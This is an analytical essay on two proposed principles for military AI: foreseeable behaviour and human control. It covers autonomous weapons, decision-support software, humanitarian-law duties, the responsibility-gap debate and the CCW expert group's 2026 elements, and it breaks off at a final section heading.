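# Foreseeable Behaviour and Human Control as Principles for Military AI

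## What the two principles say and where they come from

Military AI includes weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, and software that only advises the people who plan attacks. Two principles recur in proposals for governing it. The foreseeability principle is that armed forces should not deploy a system whose actions they cannot reasonably foresee. The control principle is that people should never hand over control of force entirely. What these principles require depends heavily on the meaning of "reasonably" and "entirely", and of a handful of technical and legal terms that people who draft such principles tend to take for granted.

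### Autonomous weapons and advisory software

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that works to protect victims of war, described how such a weapon works in its *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2021). The weapon carries a "target profile", a generalised description of a type of target, and attacks when its sensors detect a match. The user therefore does not choose the specific target or the precise time and place of the attack.

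These weapons differ from ordinary guided missiles in the order of events. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that a person using a semi-autonomous weapon picks the target or group of targets before activating it, whereas an autonomous weapon picks the target after a person activates it. The American CAPTOR mine, fielded in 1979, is a clear example of an autonomous weapon. It sat anchored in deep water listening for submarines, and released a torpedo when it detected a hostile one, without anyone approving the launch.

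A weapon can be autonomous without using artificial intelligence. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the standard definition covers missile interceptors and even landmines. Some governments have preferred a much narrower definition. The British defence ministry used to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no such weapons and planned none. The broad definition is more useful here because a landmine raises most of the same questions about foresight and control as a drone with a neural network.

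A decision-support system is software that proposes targets, plans or assessments for a person to accept or reject. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such software back to the 1970s, when developers wrote its rules by hand. Newer versions learn patterns from data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, acoustic sensor data and social media posts, and uses machine learning to pick out vehicles and structures.

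A weapon system has a human in the loop if a person must approve each engagement, and a human on the loop if it acts unless a person stops it. The Patriot air defence system and the Aegis system on warships both have automatic modes with a human on the loop, for raids too large for a crew to handle shot by shot. Operators can switch either system back to manual control. CAPTOR fitted neither description, because nobody approved or supervised its attacks once it was active.

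### The legal duties behind the principles

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, contains three duties that come up constantly in this debate. Distinction means telling military targets apart from civilians and attacking only the military targets. Soldiers who are wounded or surrendering may not be attacked either. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the expected military advantage. Precautions means taking practical steps to reduce harm to civilians, including doing "everything feasible" to verify the target, as *Targeting people* (Brehm, 2019) summarises the rule.

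Proportionality requires foresight because it depends on what the attacker expects. A commander who has no idea what a weapon will hit cannot weigh the expected harm. There is also no formula for weighing it. The British campaign group Article 36 stressed in 2013 that nobody can state the point at which harm becomes disproportionate, and that finding it takes a moral judgement.

Human Rights Watch (2019) told states that fully autonomous weapons would struggle to comply with distinction and proportionality because they lack human judgement. Article 36 shares the worry but objects to this wording. In its *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes argued that the rules bind people, so talking about a machine failing to comply already shifts the duty onto the machine. He thinks the question should be whether the people using a weapon can still do what the law requires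 of them.

### Foreseeable, predictable, reliable, understandable

These four words often stand in for one another, and they should not.

Understandability means that people can grasp why a system does what it does. A pressure mine is easy to understand because enough weight closes a switch, but nobody can predict whom it will hit. An image classifier may be predictable without being understandable. Suppose it finds every tank in a test set, but its developers cannot tell whether it responds to the tanks or to the churned mud around them. They can forecast its answers on similar pictures without knowing the reasons for them. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) treats predictability and understandability as separate demands, that AI should do what people expect and do it "for intelligible reasons". The second demand also has legal weight. A contributor to the Lieber Institute's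 *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) asks whether a process with an unexplainable outcome can count as discriminating.

Predictability is how accurately people can forecast a system's behaviour, either for each action or as a rate over many uses. For example, if trials show that an interceptor misses one incoming missile in twenty, a ship's crew can plan around that rate, but they cannot know which missiles it will miss.

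Reliability is how often a system does what it was designed to do under stated conditions, and the conditions matter as much as the score. In a 2021 speech, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Peter Maurer, then president of the ICRC, gave the example of a weapon whose sensor is set off by civilian buses shaped like troop transports, so it begins striking buses over a wide area. That weapon could have performed perfectly in tests on a range without buses.

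Foreseeability depends on the people responsible for a system as well as on the machine. A system's behaviour and effects are foreseeable if those people could reasonably expect them in the circumstances of use, given what they knew or should have found out. An officer who lays mines on the path between a village and its well can foresee that a villager will step on one, even though he cannot predict who or when. The harm is still foreseeable if he never asked whether anyone used the path, because he should have asked.

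The choice between these standards for the first principle matters a great deal. A CCW working paper (2019), submitted to the UN-hosted talks on autonomous weapons, observes that every such weapon is unpredictable to some degree because it interacts with its surroundings, and that machine learning adds more unpredictability. A standard that required predicting each action would rule out every autonomous weapon, including old sea mines. Foreseeability is a more workable standard. CAPTOR probably met it because, by CNAS's account, the weapon ignored surface ships, there were no civilian objects in its underwater surroundings, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

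The Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System, an American loitering weapon, had the opposite outcome. Its designers meant it to fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles for missile launchers, and destroy whatever matched its library of targets. It passed its tests, but these had not established what it might encounter on a longer and wider search. The Pentagon's leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended engagements was too high, especially as the search area or duration grew.

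### From a British campaign paper to the Red Cross

The best-known wording of the control principle came from an argument about British policy. In 2011 the UK's defence ministry wrote in a doctrine note that it would be "only a small technical step" from a drone that reports targets to one that fires on them using its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, conceded to the House of Lords that the results of such systems "might not be fully predictable at a very detailed level", but reassured members by promising that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control".

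Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published the following month, was an attempt to pin the promise down. The group called for "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements:

- **Information.** Operators and planners need to know about the target area, the aims of the mission, the likely effects of the weapon, and why any particular object has come up as a target.
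- **Action.** A person must start the attack by a positive act.
- **Accountability.** Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for what happens.

The first item already requires foresight, since nobody can have information about a weapon's likely effects unless somebody can anticipate them. Article 36 also wrote that a person sets the mission parameters of every autonomous weapon, but that this alone is not enough for human control.

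UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, noticed that people were repeating the phrase "meaningful human control" without the words "over individual attacks". Without those words, the phrase could mean control over a weapon system, over its critical functions, or over each attack, which are quite different demands.

Governments began discussing the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapon. From 2017 they discussed it in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which works by consensus. In November 2019 the treaty's members endorsed eleven guiding principles, set out in the CCW's *Final report* (2019). The most relevant here is that "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". Another concerns "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms at various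 stages of a weapon's life. None of the principles mentions predictability, though one calls for risk assessments during design, testing and deployment.

Retaining responsibility is also less than retaining control. Moyes described how the two could separate: a commander might be formally accountable for a weapon's results without being reasonably responsible for them, because the institution had authorised a system with too much scope for action. He thought the paragraph on human-machine interaction useful, but only as a "placeholder" for more substantial work. (The expert group has gone further since, and in 2026 it agreed a definition of lethal autonomous weapons.)

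American officials reached similar ideas through a different process. The Defense Innovation Board, an independent committee that advises the Pentagon, spent 15 months consulting engineers, generals, human rights lawyers and arms control activists. In its *AI Principles*, issued in October 2019, the board wrote that people should "exercise appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for AI systems and their outcomes. The principle most relevant to foreseeable behaviour is that each system should have an "explicit, well-defined domain of use" and be tested within that domain throughout its life. The board also recommended a means of shutting down any system that behaves in unintended ways. According to Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?*, members amended this recommendation on the day of the vote so that the shutdown could be "human or automated". The same report noted that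 the principles could conceivably permit a weapon that decides on its own to kill, as long as people remained responsible for it.

The Pentagon adopted the board's five principles in February 2020 with several edits, which appear in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Personnel remain responsible for development, deployment and use, but the Pentagon removed the word "outcomes". It also required "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, where the board had asked this only of technical experts. The shutdown clause became "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior", without specifying who or what deactivates them. It is uncertain how much influence the principles still have. Defense One (2026) reported on a new Pentagon strategy that recasts "responsible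 AI" and lists it among the "blockers" to remove, and *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers a congressional watchdog's finding.

The plainest version of the foreseeability principle came last, in May 2021, when the ICRC recommended that states prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". It objected mainly on the legal ground that such weapons have indiscriminate effects. The proposed ban covers weapons "designed or used" in this way, so the same weapon might be acceptable on the open sea but forbidden in a city. The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons aimed at people, and to restrict the rest by type of target, duration, area and situation, with a person able to step in and switch them off.

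### How much control is "not entirely" giving it up?

The control principle is weaker than a rule that a person must approve every shot. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, releases 40 small munitions over a group of vehicles, and each one finds and attacks an armoured vehicle on its own. Nobody approves those 40 choices, but a person chose the group of vehicles, the place and the moment, and so has not given up control entirely. The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis satisfy the principle for a similar reason, since a crew can intervene. A rule requiring approval of every shot would forbid all three. US policy contains no such rule. CNAS notes that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, does not require a person to be in the loop or on the loop.

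Because the human control principle is weak, almost any human involvement can pass for control. People set CAPTOR's search logic and dropped it in the water. The parties dispute whether that is enough. Article 36 insists on human control of each attack, and at least one participant in the 2019 talks wanted human judgement close in time to the attack, according to the CCW chair's summary (2019).

A stricter rule about approvals would not ensure human control either. Control has to be more than "a person pressing a button when instructed by a computer", as Article 36 (2015) put it in a later briefing. An operator who approves every strike within seconds, knowing only what is on the screen, may have less control than an officer who approves no individual shot but has limited the weapon to an empty stretch of sea for two hours.

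### Software that only advises

Both principles extend to decision-support systems because of that operator. This software doesn't fire weapons, and a person formally makes every decision. But a program might search thousands of aerial images and flag a few buildings, and the analyst would see what it flagged and probably never look at what it passed over. Wood and colleagues list the known hazards, including framing effects, where the way a choice is presented sways the decision, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If these are strong enough, the software is in control even though the procedure still shows a human decision.

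The duty of precautions makes foreseeability important, because people who must verify a target will not know what to check unless they have some idea of when the software is likely to be wrong. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, considers this the central problem of military AI, asking whether the conditions for responsible human judgement can survive when people delegate critical functions to opaque algorithms. The Defense Innovation Board was more optimistic. It held that using AI to support command decisions is consistent with the duty to take precautions, and better information can indeed make a target easier to verify.

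The founding texts cover this software unevenly. The CCW principles and the ICRC's proposed prohibitions are about weapons. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons did not address broader uses of AI, but its 2020 principles apply to "both combat and non-combat functions". PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* reported at the time that they covered systems that scan aerial imagery for targets. Article 36 had covered the same software indirectly in 2013, when it asked that operators know why it had suggested an object as a target.

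## Why foresight and control are demanded, and the objections

Following these principles may require an armed force to leave a useful weapon in storage because nobody can predict what it will do, or to slow down a fast one so that a person can keep up with it. Supporters think the principles are worth these disadvantages, and they argue from the law of war, the conditions for blaming someone, and what people owe each other when they kill. These arguments differ in strength, and they do not all support the same principle.

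### The legal argument

The argument from the law of war goes like this:

1. Anyone who launches an attack must first judge whether its expected effects are lawful.
2. Nobody can judge the lawfulness of effects they cannot foresee.
3. Therefore nobody may lawfully attack with a system whose effects they cannot foresee.

The duty to judge an attack beforehand comes from the rules on proportionality and precautions. Autonomous weapons make this harder because their users do not choose the exact target or moment. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, first published in October 2025, treats each engagement as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, since nobody can assess anything after that. Before activation, the user must therefore be satisfied that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, anywhere in the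 area and at any time while the weapon is active. The user must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes.

It is easier to predict whether some targets will remain lawful than others. An enemy submarine that is a lawful target at dawn is still one at noon, but a civilian truck borrowed by an army is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and a soldier can be wounded and become protected within seconds. The ICRC would therefore limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. It also rejects ignorance as a defence. In its view, an officer who activates a weapon without knowing what else might trigger it is making an indiscriminate attack, just like one who expects civilian vehicles to trigger it. The paper compares this to "blind firing".

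The philosopher Nathan Wood thinks critics of autonomous weapons misread the law. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood (2026) argues that distinction is a rule about attacks rather than weapons. He tests this on an imaginary command centre in a city, where five to ten civilians work and up to twenty civilian deaths would be proportionate. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. The attacker also has a small armed drone that recognises uniforms well and firearms less well. The attacker knows the drone will probably shoot three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, because he is directing it at a military target, he expects fewer deaths, and the bomb cannot distinguish between people at all.

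The example is a persuasive objection to the claim that a weapon is unlawful whenever it misidentifies civilians as soldiers. It does not refute the legal argument, though, because the attacker knows which objects the drone misidentifies and roughly how many people it will kill by mistake. Without that knowledge, he could not tell whether the drone or the bomb would do less harm.

The underlying disagreement between Wood and the ICRC is about what counts as one attack. If the whole raid is one attack on a command centre, the death of a secretary is incidental harm. If each engagement is a separate attack, the drone's shot at the secretary is an attack on a civilian, and the attacker expected it. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about this.

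Wood's attacker has a forecast rather than certainty, and some people object that a known error rate is foresight enough, since gunners plan around the spread of their shells without knowing where each one will land. The ICRC doubts that this reasoning holds for complex swarms, where any forecast would consist of probabilities based on the inputs someone had anticipated. It finds it "difficult to accept" that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis.

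The comparison with shells is only partly sound. Shells scatter around the aiming point, and their misses are mostly independent of each other, whereas software errors cluster. A drone that confuses mops with rifles is likely to do so repeatedly, and so is every other drone running the same software. Users can therefore foresee how many wrong engagements to expect from an error rate only if they also know what kinds of situation produce the errors and whether they are about to meet them.

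### The responsibility gap

The argument about blame takes more steps:

1. A person is fairly to blame for a death only if he or she could have foreseen and controlled what caused it.
2. Some autonomous weapons will kill people in ways that nobody could have foreseen or controlled.
3. So nobody will be fairly to blame for some of the deaths.
4. It is wrong to fight with weapons that cause deaths for which nobody is to blame.
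5. Therefore it is wrong to fight with these weapons.

In 2004, Andreas Matthias named the situation in step 3 the "responsibility gap". He argued that if a learning machine of any kind keeps changing its own behaviour, its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do, so it would be unfair to blame them. Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war in 2007. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have clearly tried to surrender, and asked who should answer for the attack. The programmers may have warned everyone that the machine would learn, the officer who sent it did not choose the target, and punishing the aircraft makes no sense. Sparrow thought the least people owe their enemies is for someone to accept responsibility for their deaths.

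The argument about blame is a stronger claim than the usual worries about proliferation or abuse by governments, as Robillard (2017) explains in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*. Better policy might remove those worries, but the argument about blame, if it works, applies in principle even to a careful government.

The weakest step in the responsibility-gap argument is the claim that nobody could have foreseen the death. Suppose an officer launches a weapon over a town knowing that he cannot predict its behaviour. He could not foresee the particular death, but he could foresee that the weapon might kill someone, so he is to blame for the launch. Wood and Rebera (2026) similarly argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that using an unpredictable system may be negligent if its users can foresee that the unpredictability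 is likely to lead to dangerous results. A true gap is rarer, because it arises only when a weapon has been carefully tested, its users have a well-founded expectation of how it will behave, and it then does something nobody had reason to suspect. The same can happen with a guided missile, and people generally call it an accident.

A milder version of the worry is harder to dismiss. While the Defense Innovation Board (DIB) was drafting its principles, the philosopher Seth Lazar sent it *Comments for the DIB Consultation on AI Policy Principles*, which describes responsibility for an AI system's decisions as "diffused" and "diluted". It is diffused among the people who designed the system, prepared its training data and set it going, and diluted because none of them can fully predict what the system will do. Lazar cares about this because people who expect blame take more care, and because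 being able to blame wrongdoers matters for its own sake.

He nevertheless thinks the worry is least plausible in armed forces, which already have clear rules about who answers for what a unit does. He is right that someone accountable can always be found in a chain of command, but that officer may have merely held the post and not deserve the blame. Moyes raised the same problem about officers who are formally accountable for a weapon with too much scope.

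Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject step 4. They share Sparrow's assumptions about rights in war but think the crucial question is whether a weapon redistributes the risks of war fairly, not who is responsible. People tolerate some blameless deaths from other machinery, provided that its makers meet decent standards and those exposed to the danger get a fair deal. However, civilians in somebody else's war rarely get much in return for the risk, so this test may be demanding.

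Another reply is that somebody could volunteer for the blame. In 2022 Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed a "moral gambit", in which a person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, including actions that nobody predicted or intended. *A Moral Bind?* (2023), a response to their proposal, says that nobody may use the weapon without such a person. The volunteer has to understand the risks and be free to refuse. Taddeo and Blanchard would allow the gambit only for non-lethal systems, which in their sense include those meant to destroy equipment but not those meant to kill people.

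The gambit would probably make officers more careful, but accepting responsibility does not give them the knowledge they lack. If two officers each sign for an identical weapon, one weapon may behave well while the other does something terrible that nobody had reason to expect. The second officer owes the victims an explanation and perhaps should resign, yet he has behaved no worse than the first. Both ran a risk, and whether they were wrong to do so depends on what they knew about it. Officers' freedom to refuse is also hard to guarantee in an organisation where people are expected to follow orders.

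In *Taming the Killer Robot*, Galliott, Cappuccio and Wyatt similarly propose that commanders and developers treat the unpredictable outcomes of opaque AI as "calculated risks" for which they are to some extent accountable. But calculating a risk requires some idea of what might happen and how often, so this reply also depends on foresight.

### Negligence, recklessness and criminal intent

Much of the argument about blame depends on what a person should have known, and the word "reasonably" brings that standard into the foreseeability principle. Lawyers distinguish degrees of fault. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American text, a negligent person fails to notice a serious risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, while a reckless person notices the risk and carries on. Someone acts intentionally if they want the result, and many legal systems treat a person who is practically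 certain of the result in much the same way.

Some anti-tank weapons search for the sound or ground vibration of heavy vehicles, and Wood notes that they may mistake farm machinery for armoured vehicles. Suppose an officer sends one over farmland at harvest time and it destroys a combine harvester, killing the driver. If he never asked about farm traffic, he was negligent. If he had read a warning about this risk and launched the weapon anyway, with no pressing reason, he was reckless. If he wanted to ruin the harvest, he acted with intent. But if the weapon hit the harvester because of a manufacturing fault that no inspection would have found, he was not at fault, and the death was not reasonably foreseeable.

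The standard therefore demands more than honesty but less than perfect knowledge. Military lawyers call one part of it the Rendulic rule, after Lothar Rendulic, a German general who devastated the Norwegian region of Finnmark in 1944. He wrongly believed that Soviet troops were about to pursue him through it, but an American tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him on that charge because the danger had looked real to him at the time. Under the rule, as Wood describes it, courts judge commanders on the information reasonably available when they decided. This protects an officer who makes an honest mistake but not one who avoids finding out, since the duty of precautions requires him to gather what information he feasibly can.

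Wood stresses that the standard for what a person should know varies with their position. An infantryman in a trench can see that an enemy is badly wounded, but a pilot overhead cannot, and the law doesn't expect him to. By the same reasoning, if an armed force bought AI weapons its officers could not understand, the law would expect those officers to know less. Also applying the standard to the people who choose and approve the weapons would avoid this.

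Convicting someone of a war crime takes more than showing that he was at fault. The Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Under the statute, a person intends a consequence if he means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In the 2009 case against the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba, the court's judges read the second condition as requiring awareness that the consequence is almost certain, so recklessness is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, however, accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians in the case of Stanislav Galić, a general who commanded forces besieging Sarajevo.

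Suppose an officer has read that his weapon picks a wrong target about once in 200 engagements. He launches it once and it kills a farmer. He knew this might happen, but the odds were heavily against it, so a prosecutor who has to prove near-certainty will fail even if the launch was reckless. If he launches the weapon a thousand times, at least one wrong engagement becomes almost certain. Even then he can answer that he aimed at tanks every time and that the law tolerates some incidental deaths, which is essentially Wood's defence of the drone in the command centre. The prosecutor also has to prove what the officer knew at the time, and the records needed to prove it may not exist.

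Command responsibility, which Heller (2023) discusses separately from direct responsibility, does not solve the problem. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be guilty of his troops' crimes if he should have known about them and failed to take steps to prevent them. That standard is close to negligence, but it applies only when a subordinate has committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. A commander might therefore go to prison for a massacre by his soldiers that he should have known about, but not for one by his drones that he should have foreseen. This is a gap in criminal law, but it may not be a moral one, since everyone can agree that he was at fault. His state may still owe compensation, and a court martial may be able to punish him for neglecting his duty.

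### Whether a person should make the decision

The remaining argument, which supporters often express in terms of human dignity, would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake:

1. Killing a person rightly requires somebody to consider whether that person should die.
2. A machine cannot consider this, because all it does is match sensor data to a target profile.
3. Therefore letting a machine settle who dies wrongs the person it kills, even if that person is a lawful target.

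Lazar looks for the "rational kernel" in this intuition. He suggests that people value relations of mutual respect, and that personally making a grave decision about someone involves paying attention to them. He also thinks we want people to act for the right reasons rather than get the right result by luck.

George Orwell described a case of such attention from the Spanish Civil War. He had an enemy soldier within range who was running along a trench and holding up his trousers with both hands, and he did not shoot, though the law would have allowed it. Wood and Rebera have this sort of judgement in mind when they warn that a targeting system may correctly identify lawful targets yet miss the considerations that bear on whether to attack them.

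Lazar ends up rejecting the argument in the case of war. Many soldiers fight to protect or avenge their friends, and he calls the idea that they kill with care and attention for their victims "unrealistic at best". A defender can answer that a standard may be right even if people often fall short of it, and that Orwell could spare the man only because he was there. But soldiers who have the discretion to show mercy can also use it to be cruel.

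Another difficulty is finding a version of the argument that forbids autonomous drones but permits artillery. If somebody must consider each person separately, the argument also counts against artillery, whose crews seldom see the people they hit. If considering the group is enough, an officer who thinks about the platoon in a trench before sending autonomous drones has considered its members as much as a gunner would.

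The argument is also narrower than the control principle. It concerns the killing of people, so it gives no reason to object to a machine that shoots down missiles. Lazar observes that even a rule against AI making life-and-death decisions would probably exempt Phalanx, a gun that warships use against incoming missiles. The argument fits the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons aimed at people much better than it fits a general demand for control.

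### How the two principles come apart

The legal argument supports foresight, the dignity argument supports control, and the argument about blame supports both. The two demands are separate, and a system can meet one while failing the other:

| | People can step in once it is running | People cannot step in once it is running |
|---|---|---|
| **Its behaviour is reasonably foreseeable** | A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles while an operator watches | An anti-radiation missile fired into an area where the only transmitters are military radars |
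| **Its behaviour is not reasonably foreseeable** | Opaque software that flags possible threats to a guard, who decides what to do | The same software in an armed drone that is out of contact |

An anti-radiation missile homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally cannot tell a military transmitter from a civilian one. If someone fires it into an area with both kinds, it may well hit a civilian one. Wood, in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, calls this predictable misbehaviour and blames the user, who knew or should have known how the missile works. Objections to opaque machine learning do not apply to such a simple device, which illustrates Wood and colleagues' broader point that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another.

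Wood and Rebera's examples of opaque software include a security service's program that flags an unarmed man as a threat, for reasons nobody could have predicted. An officer looks at the video, sees that the man has no weapon, and takes no further action. If the same program is running in an autonomous weapon out of radio contact, nobody can stop it. Its users may not be able to set sensible limits beforehand, because they do not know which mistakes to guard against.

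Control can therefore make up for some lack of foresight. Galliott and colleagues ask for systems that stay safe and controllable even when they behave unexpectedly. But control has limits. The officer caught the error only because it was visible on the video and he had time to look.

Foresight can also serve some of the purposes of control. Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, argues that people can keep both control of and responsibility for a weapon that is fully autonomous after launch, as long as it works as an extension of their will. He resists accounts of meaningful human control that would implicitly forbid all such weapons. On his view, a pilot who chooses when and where to fire the anti-radiation missile still controls it. This view is compatible with the weak principle that people should never hand over control entirely, but not with a demand for control until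 impact. The out-of-contact drone fails both standards, because its user cannot extend his will through something whose behaviour he cannot anticipate.

### Comparing machines with soldiers

A common objection to both principles is that soldiers are unpredictable too. Armies deploy nineteen-year-olds whose minds nobody can inspect, and some of them panic or commit crimes. Wood makes a similar point about assault dogs, which are opaque but can be highly reliable. So opacity alone is no reason to reject a system.

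Still, the comparison leaves out important differences. Lazar grants that people are often as hard to predict as AI, but a soldier can explain himself afterwards, and others can challenge the explanation if it is self-serving. Soldiers also differ from one another, so if one mistakes a broom for a rifle, the man beside him may notice, whereas a second drone with the same software will probably make the same mistake.

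Wood proposes a fairer benchmark in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*. He thinks asking whether a weapon is reliable is pointless unless the task and the user are specified. A rifle may jam more often in a desert than in a forest, but a trained marine who keeps the sand out may get better results there than a novice would in a laboratory. He would therefore compare people using autonomous weapons with people using ordinary ones, rather than comparing machines with humans. This makes predictability depend partly on the user, just as a dog is more predictable to its owner than to a stranger.

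The proposal fits the foreseeability principle well, since foreseeability depends on what the responsible people know. The comparison could still mislead if it covered only error rates. Suppose a team with autonomous drones makes half as many wrong engagements per attack as a team with rifles, but the drones are so cheap that the army carries out three times as many attacks. The number of wrong engagements then rises by half. An average can also hide who is harmed, since a drone might make fewer errors than soldiers overall but far more around people carrying long-handled tools.

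The most serious objection to human control is that it might lead to more deaths. The roboticist Ronald Arkin made this case in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. As Schieman summarises it, soldiers frequently break the laws of war, so robots need only break them less often. Arkin drew on an official survey of American troops in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted mistreating civilians or damaging their property unnecessarily. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe a method for assessing an autonomous weapon's "legal and ethical readiness", intended to reduce civilian harm. Lazar goes further and would make adopting AI a duty wherever it lowers the risk of civilian casualties, because the law already requires feasible precautions.

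That duty can also count against autonomous weapons. The ICRC points out that if another weapon would let a person intervene before the strike, or warn civilians, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to use it instead. Lazar's example is a weapon that disarms itself when the danger to civilians rises after launch. The three arguments concern machines that start attacks and give no reason to object to one that withholds fire. An army could have the protective software and still require human approval for attacks.

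Arkin's argument also depends on the foreseeability principle. Showing that a machine is more accurate than soldiers requires measuring both in conditions like those of the coming attack, and those measurements also make much of the machine's behaviour foreseeable. His argument conflicts only with the control principle, and only if the machine is more accurate and human approval makes the results worse. Giving up human approval is fairly easy to justify in missile defence, because the target is not a person and approving every shot could be too slow to save the ship. Requiring a human decision for attacks on people would then mean accepting the deaths of some civilians who would otherwise have lived.

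## What current rules require

No treaty in force deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so a lawyer reviewing one must check it against several texts with different legal force. The general law of war binds every state. In September 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed on a set of non-binding "elements" about autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 binds American forces, but the Pentagon can change it. NATO and the nuclear powers have made political promises. The texts that cover autonomy in the most detail are also the easiest for a government to abandon.

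### Treaty law and legal reviews

The main written source is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that most states have joined, though the United States and Turkey have not. Article 51 prohibits indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the protocol requires. States outside the treaty generally accept a ban on indiscriminate attacks as customary law, which binds American and Turkish forces too.

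Under Article 36, a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must also conduct a legal review to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. A drone that hunts radar transmitters might pass review for use over the open sea but fail for use near a busy civilian airport. Reviewers cannot decide either case without a fair idea of how the drone behaves. Yet the protocol does not prescribe tests or require states to publish their findings.

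Membership of the protocol is a poor guide to what states do. Ukraine's delegate said at the September talks that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some members have none, according to automatic transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The United States reviews its weapons under its own policy.

Software makes reviews harder because an update can change what a weapon attacks without any visible change. In its *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft of the elements, the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS) asked states to review any modification with a significant impact on a weapon's targeting functions or expected effects. Ukraine considered this an important safeguard, but on the day before the talks ended, the American delegate said his government could not accept the provision, according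 to the United Nations transcript. Turkey objected to a neighbouring clause on new weapons because it borrowed wording from Article 36 of a treaty Turkey has not joined.

### The elements agreed in September 2026

The CCW's expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after three years of work under a Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch. The group's mandate was to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", so delegates could agree on content before deciding whether it should become a treaty. Several delegations stressed that they were not writing law. Turkey went furthest. According to the United Nations transcript, it accepted the word "must" only where it reflected a state's existing obligations, and denied that the text necessarily reflected settled customary law.

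A weapon therefore cannot be illegal merely because it does not meet the elements. The elements still matter to lawyers because Russia, China and the United States did not block them, and because they are likely to be the starting point for any later treaty.

Their scope depends on a definition in paragraph 25. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), by the international lawyer Aurel Sari, quotes it in full. In short, it covers a combination of weapons and technology that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", resulting in loss of life, without intervention by the system's operator. In den Bosch stated for the record that a system's capability matters rather than its purpose. A ship's gun built to shoot down missiles could therefore fall within the definition if it could also kill people.

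The chair also clarified that a weapon falls outside the definition when people choose a particular group of targets themselves, such as a specific formation of vehicles, but not when they give it a whole class of targets and let it find its own. On that reading, the CBU-105 bomb would apparently fall outside the definition when an aircrew releases it over a column they have picked, but a drone sent to find any tank in a valley would fall inside.

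The definition also excludes decision-support software, at least when people use it only for advice. The boundary is less clear in a network of sensors, analytical programs and weapons. Sari points out that the components that identify and attack a target may change with the circumstances, and that a component might fall within the definition merely because it can contribute to an autonomous attack. If so, states might have to legally review sensors and software that nobody regards as weapons. He doubts that the group intended this.

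The definition was only one of the things that changed during drafting. The table compares the treatment of foreseeability and control in three versions.

| | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ban on use where effects cannot be anticipated and limited** | Included as a prohibition | Included as a prohibition | Apparently kept, with "must" in place of "prohibited" |
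| **"Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable"** | No such clause, but people must be able to understand a system's capabilities and limits | All four requirements included | All four removed |
| **Human judgement and control** | Five measures, including a restriction to military objects | Four measures, without that restriction | "Control and human judgment", with measures but no reference to ethical considerations |

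### Effects that nobody can anticipate

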